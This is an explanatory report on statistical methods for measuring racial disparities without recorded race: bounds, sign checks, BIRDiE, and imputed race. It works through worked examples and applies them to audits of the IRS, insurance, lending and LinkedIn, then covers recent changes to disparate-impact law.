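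The example is unusual because of its dosing rule, a regression that Kallus and colleagues fitted on "all other variables" in the records. They list ethnicity and genotype among those variables. They were following a published algorithm by the International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium, which also uses race and both genes, according to a table in *Verification of Pharmacogenetics-Based Warfarin Dosing Algorithms in Han-Chinese Patients*.

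A clinic that uses such a rule must already have each patient's race on file to calculate the dose, so it could measure the disparity directly, without bounds. Hiding race was a reasonable way to test the method, but a lender or health plan that never collected race is in a different situation.

Genotype was also a better proxy than most auditors could expect to have, because it both predicted race and was an input to the dosing decision. Proxies that predict the decision narrow the interval, but a lender's approvals should not depend on surname or address in this way, and Kallus and colleagues point out that it would be illegal if they did.

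An auditor who knows which inputs a lender's formula uses, such as income, debts and credit score, could get much tighter bounds from a survey that records those inputs together with race than from the census. But such a survey is hard to find for the right population. For warfarin, an auditor would need data on race, genotype and medication from comparable patients, and the census records only race.

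### Whether wide bounds are useful

A regulator could fairly object that intervals like the mortgage ones are useless for enforcement. No agency could calculate damages like those in the Ally case from an interval that includes harm to either group. If courts required the whole interval to lie above zero, lenders would be safest from enforcement where the proxies were weakest. That would be odd, because the law is the reason lenders have no race data.

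Kallus and colleagues reply that a wide interval is a useful warning against drawing conclusions that the data cannot support. A single estimate hides the problem and is easy to attack, since a lender's expert can get a very different number by choosing another estimator. An interval that is narrow and excludes zero is strong evidence of a disparity, because it does not depend on an untestable assumption about how race and decisions are related. The lender could still dispute the race probabilities, but not the choice of estimator. An agency could use the end of the interval nearest zero as a minimum when calculating damages.

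The reply is convincing about what the data can prove, although an interval that includes zero does not clear the lender either. But an agency still has to decide whether to open a case when the evidence is ambiguous. An estimate based on a plausible assumption may then be more useful than an interval too wide to rule out much, provided the agency states the assumption and can defend it. Kallus and colleagues think wide intervals can also help at this stage, in deciding whether better auxiliary data would be worth paying for. In the warfarin study, for example, adding medication to genotype established the direction of the disparity for Black patients.

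Other researchers have looked for more definite answers. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, mention the bounds as an existing approach but make a different assumption about surnames, which yields a single estimate. Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, also use bounds, which were up to 5.5 times tighter in their tests, but their method requires the true race of a small subset of people.

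## Narrower estimates and present-day audits, 2023 to 2026

Researchers who wanted a more definite answer than the bounds of Kallus and colleagues had to supplement the two datasets with either race records for some people in the primary dataset or an assumption about how names relate to decisions.

### Checking two signs in a small sample

Elzayn and colleagues added race records for a small part of the primary dataset. A company might get these records from a voluntary survey, and a government agency might match its files to voter rolls. The auditor uses the records to check whether two existing estimates, the weighted one and the regression on race probabilities, err in opposite directions.

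Let q be the probability that a person with given proxies belongs to group a. With unlimited data and correct probabilities,

weighted estimate = δ − E[Cov(Ŷ, 1{A = a} | q)] / Var(1{A = a})

regression estimate = δ + E[Cov(Ŷ, q | A)] / Var(q).

The first covariance is positive if members of group a do better than members of group b with the same q. The second is positive if, within each racial group, people whose names and addresses are more typical of group a do better. When both are positive, the weighted estimate is too low and the regression estimate is too high. When both are negative, the reverse is true. In either case, the true disparity lies between the two estimates. When the signs differ, both estimates err in the same direction.

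In the same two neighbourhoods, a different lender might approve 80% of group a and 60% of group b in the high-income one, and 75% and 55% in the other. Both covariances would then be positive. In the original example the first is negative because that lender favours group b within neighbourhoods.

| | New lender | Original example |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted estimate | 5.2 | 18.4 |
| True disparity | 22 | 10 |
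| Regression on probabilities | 32.5 | 115 |
| Bounds without race records | −47 to +65 | −14 to +94 |

For the new lender, the true disparity lies between the two estimates, an interval about a quarter as wide as the original bounds. For the original lender, an auditor who skipped the sign check would report a range of 18.4 to 115, which excludes the true disparity of 10. With the check, the auditor would learn that both estimates are too high, so the disparity must be below 18.4. Combining this with the older bounds leaves a range of −14 to +18.4.

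Elzayn and colleagues tested the method on voter files from six southern states that record race. They trained a model to predict who voted in 2016, then measured how its predictions differed between Black and non-Black voters. Each test used 150,000 voters, with race known for a random 1,500. Both their bounds and those of Kallus and colleagues always contained the true disparity, allowing for sampling error. The new bounds were 3.8 times narrower on average and up to 5.5 times narrower, and they almost always showed which group the model favoured. The older bounds consistently ran from about −50 to +50 points.

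The older bounds use no race records from the primary dataset, so it would be fairer to compare the new bounds with an estimate from the 1,500 records alone. If a fifth of those voters were Black, a direct estimate of the demographic disparity would have a 95% confidence interval at most about 13 points wide. The new bounds must have averaged about 26 points wide. An auditor who knows the race of a random sample of people may therefore not need the sign check.

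The check is more useful when the people whose race is known are unrepresentative. For example, the racial gap among registered voters may differ from the gap among other taxpayers, but the two covariances could still have the same signs in both groups, which the auditor has to assume.

### Racial disparities in tax audits

The method grew out of a study of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which does not collect taxpayers' race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) analysed about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly from tax year 2014. They estimated race with a version of BISG that also uses first names, and checked the signs using taxpayers they could match to self-reported race.

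The IRS audited Black taxpayers at an estimated 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The estimated gap was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points, which is large compared with the overall audit rate of 0.54%.

Kallus and colleagues' bounds could not establish even the direction of this gap. Suppose 12% of taxpayers were Black, matching the Black share of American adults in 2010. If they received all the audits, their audit rate would be 4.5%. If they received none, the rate for everyone else would be about 0.6%. Without a useful proxy, the gap could therefore be anywhere from −0.6 to +4.5 percentage points. Names and addresses narrow this range, but evidently not enough to exclude zero.

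The researchers also looked for the cause. Among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, the IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. The gap remained when the researchers compared claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax. They then simulated selection rules using nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers. A rule that targeted overclaimed credits, as the IRS says its main programme for these claimants does, selected Black claimants more often than others. A rule that targeted the most underreported tax of any kind selected them less often, because the largest sums came from people with hidden business income, who were disproportionately not Black.

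### Comparing surnames within one place

McCartan and colleagues estimated disparities without race records for the people in the primary dataset by assuming that surname does not predict the outcome once race, place and other observed traits are known. Under this assumption, for example, White voters named Smith are as likely to be Democrats as White voters named Thomas in the same area. The method is called BIRDiE, short for Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation.

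A single neighbourhood with two equally common surnames is enough to show how it works. Of the people with the first surname, 80% belong to group a, and the lender approves 65%. Of those with the second, 20% belong to group a, and the lender approves 35%. Write x for group a's approval rate and y for group b's. If surname itself has no effect, then

0.8x + 0.2y = 0.65 and 0.2x + 0.8y = 0.35.

The only solution is x = 75% and y = 25%, a gap of 50 points. The weighted estimator gives 18 points for the same data.

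An auditor can repeat this in every area and then average the results, weighted by where each group lives. Because every comparison is between people in the same place, the method allows location to have its own effect on the outcome. That effect drove the ordinary regression to 115 points in the original example. Real surnames are numerous and often rare, so solving the equations directly can give approval rates below 0% or above 100%. McCartan and colleagues therefore fit a Bayesian model that rules out impossible rates and can share information between areas.

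BIRDiE was tested on North Carolina's voter file, which records race. The true gap between Black and White voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 points. Weighting gave an estimate of 24.1 points and BIRDiE gave 48.5, so BIRDiE's error was about 80% smaller. When applied to IRS data, BIRDiE showed that Black and Hispanic taxpayers claimed the mortgage interest deduction much less often than White and Asian taxpayers. Differences in home ownership could not fully explain this.

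The assumption fails if a decision-maker reacts to names. Suppose the lender in the example looks only at surnames, approving 65% of applicants with the first surname and 35% with the second. The true racial gap is then 18 points, so the weighted estimate is exactly right and BIRDiE's estimate of 50 points is wrong. The auditor's data are the same in both cases, and the bounds of Kallus and colleagues, −10 to +70 points, include both 18 and 50.

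Besides discrimination by name, a problem can arise when a political campaign uses surnames to decide which voters to contact. Broad racial categories also cause problems. Within the group that the census calls Asian, a surname can indicate country of origin, and outcomes may differ by country of origin. McCartan and colleagues offer a correction for this second problem, using information on which names belong to which ethnic groups.

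With more surnames than racial groups, the data can sometimes contradict the assumption, because there may be no single set of approval rates that fits all the equations. But this check would miss a lender whose approval rate falls in exact proportion to how strongly a surname suggests group b. One set of rates would then fit all the equations, but the gap between those rates would be too large.

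### A version for credit approval

Sam Fisher, Dmitry Lesnik and Tobias Schäfer adapted the idea to lending in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, dated November 2025. All three work for Stratyfy, a vendor, so they have a commercial interest. They return to the regression on race probabilities, which gives wrong estimates when location has its own effect on approval. To avoid this, they estimate race from surname alone and accept a noisier result. They also start from the racial make-up of people at each income level, which should be closer to that of loan applicants than the general population's is.

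Their test used partly synthetic mortgage data for Los Angeles in 2023. They measured the approval rate of Black applicants as a fraction of the White rate. The typical error fell from 10.6 percentage points with the weighted estimator to 2.2 with theirs. But they changed the starting racial make-up as well as the estimator, so the new estimator may not account for all of the improvement. Public mortgage files omit surnames, so the test could not show whether real surnames are unrelated to approval among people of the same race.

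Some evidence suggests that weighting misses part of the gap. Fisher and colleagues cite work by Greenwald and others on small-business loan applications from 2017 to 2019, in which weighting by BISG probabilities gave an approval gap of 1.4 points, while race probabilities based on images gave 2.3.

### Imputed race in insurance

Many analysts still assign each person a single race. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *lBISG*, worked out how this affects estimated gaps under BIRDiE's assumption. Within one area, the estimated gap equals the true gap multiplied by one minus the sum of the two groups' error rates, where a group's error rate is the share of people labelled as members who do not belong to it. In the two-surname neighbourhood both rates are 20%, so the estimate is 50 × 0.6, or 30 points. Single labels also distort counts. In Florida's voter file, assigning everyone their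 most likely race overstated the White share by 5.8 points, while averaging the probabilities understated it by 1.4 points.

Their main contribution extends race estimation to groups that the census surname tables omit. They replace the tables with lists of typical names, which a language model can generate, and use the groups' geographic distribution to convert the lists into probabilities. The new probabilities, when used in BIRDiE, gave nearly the same disparity estimates as ordinary BISG. An auditor could therefore study a more specific ethnic group, or another country, but would still depend on the assumption about names.

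In insurance, the usual fairness test is a regression that compares prices by race while holding other factors constant. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) studied this regression when race is imputed. With no other factors included, the coefficient for each imputed label is a weighted average of the true group effects. If 70% of the people labelled Black are Black and 30% are White, the "Black" coefficient is 0.7 times the Black effect plus 0.3 times the White effect. This averaging pulls the estimated disparity towards zero.

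They then linked North Carolina voters, whose race is on record, to car insurance premiums by ZIP code. Here the estimates could be too large as well as too small. The labelling errors varied with a ZIP code's racial make-up and economic conditions, and were still related to premiums after the regression controlled for other factors. Chen and colleagues had found a similar problem in mortgages.

Prices by ZIP code are an unusually easy case for the weighted estimator, because neighbours of different races pay the same premium. An insurer's actual prices also depend on the driver, so a full audit would not have this advantage.

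Regulators are considering tests of this kind. Xin and colleagues cite Colorado's draft testing framework under state law SB21-169 and New York's Insurance Circular Letter No. 7. They report that several emerging frameworks would let insurers infer race by accepted statistical methods when they have no direct record of it. A regression on the inferred labels produces one coefficient per group, with a standard error that omits the uncertainty from missing race data.

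### Audits inside technology companies

LinkedIn now uses estimated race to check whether its ranking systems treat members unequally. Osoba, He and colleagues, who built the measurement system at LinkedIn, describe it in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026). About 6% of LinkedIn's US members have reported their race in a voluntary survey. The team first tried to correct statistically for who chose to answer, which gave the right direction of bias but not the right size. They settled on combining BISG probabilities with the survey answers.

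Much of the design protects members' privacy. One team holds the race estimates and another holds the ranking scores and outcomes. Before the calculation, the system randomly changes some survey answers so that nobody can be sure what a member reported. The teams exchange encrypted data, and the software matches members and adds up the weighted outcomes without decrypting individual records. Only the totals are decrypted, and the system then deletes all data on individual members.

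LinkedIn's measures are versions of the weighted estimator, so they produce point estimates rather than bounds, with resampling to test whether a difference could be due to chance. McCartan and colleagues note that weighting is appropriate for auditing an algorithm if the race model includes all the information that the algorithm uses. A job recommendation system presumably uses members' skills and work history, which BISG does not, so LinkedIn's estimates could still be biased.

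The 6% who reported their race could help here, since Elzayn and colleagues use this kind of sample to check the signs. These volunteers may not be typical, but the signs are easier to get right than the exact gap, which the LinkedIn team found hard to estimate from this group.

Other companies have built similar systems. In a 2022 settlement with the US housing department, Meta agreed to measure and reduce racial differences in ad delivery. It uses a privacy-protecting version of BISG to do so, as Elzayn and colleagues describe. Airbnb compares booking acceptance rates using race estimates from an outside partner, according to Osoba and colleagues.

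Among audits of real decisions without race records, the IRS study is the clearest example of reporting a range. But its researchers used the narrower bounds that depend on the sign assumption, and considered the bounds from Kallus and colleagues largely uninformative.

### The law on disparate impact in lending

Federal support for this kind of audit in lending has largely disappeared. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* explains. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB issued a final rule removing disparate-impact liability from Regulation B, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The deleted provision, known as the "effects test", had been in the regulation since 1977. The agency set July 21 as the effective date in its notice of the rule,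 *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

The CFPB had already changed its practice. According to a summary by the law firm Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau told Congress in spring 2026 that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A pricing gap calculated from estimated race, like the one in the Ally case, is not direct evidence of intent.

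The rule faces at least two lawsuits. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups asked a federal court in Massachusetts to overturn it (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Rouzer wrote for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. Law360 reported this as the second suit in *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

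States can also act on their own. Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including those in lending. New Jersey has had its own disparate-impact rules since late 2025. The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to stop them, and Lee (2026), in *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*, quotes its lawyers calling them the most aggressive in the country. If the rules survive, lenders in New Jersey will still have a reason to look for racial gaps in their decisions, and they will have to estimate race for most loans other than mortgages.
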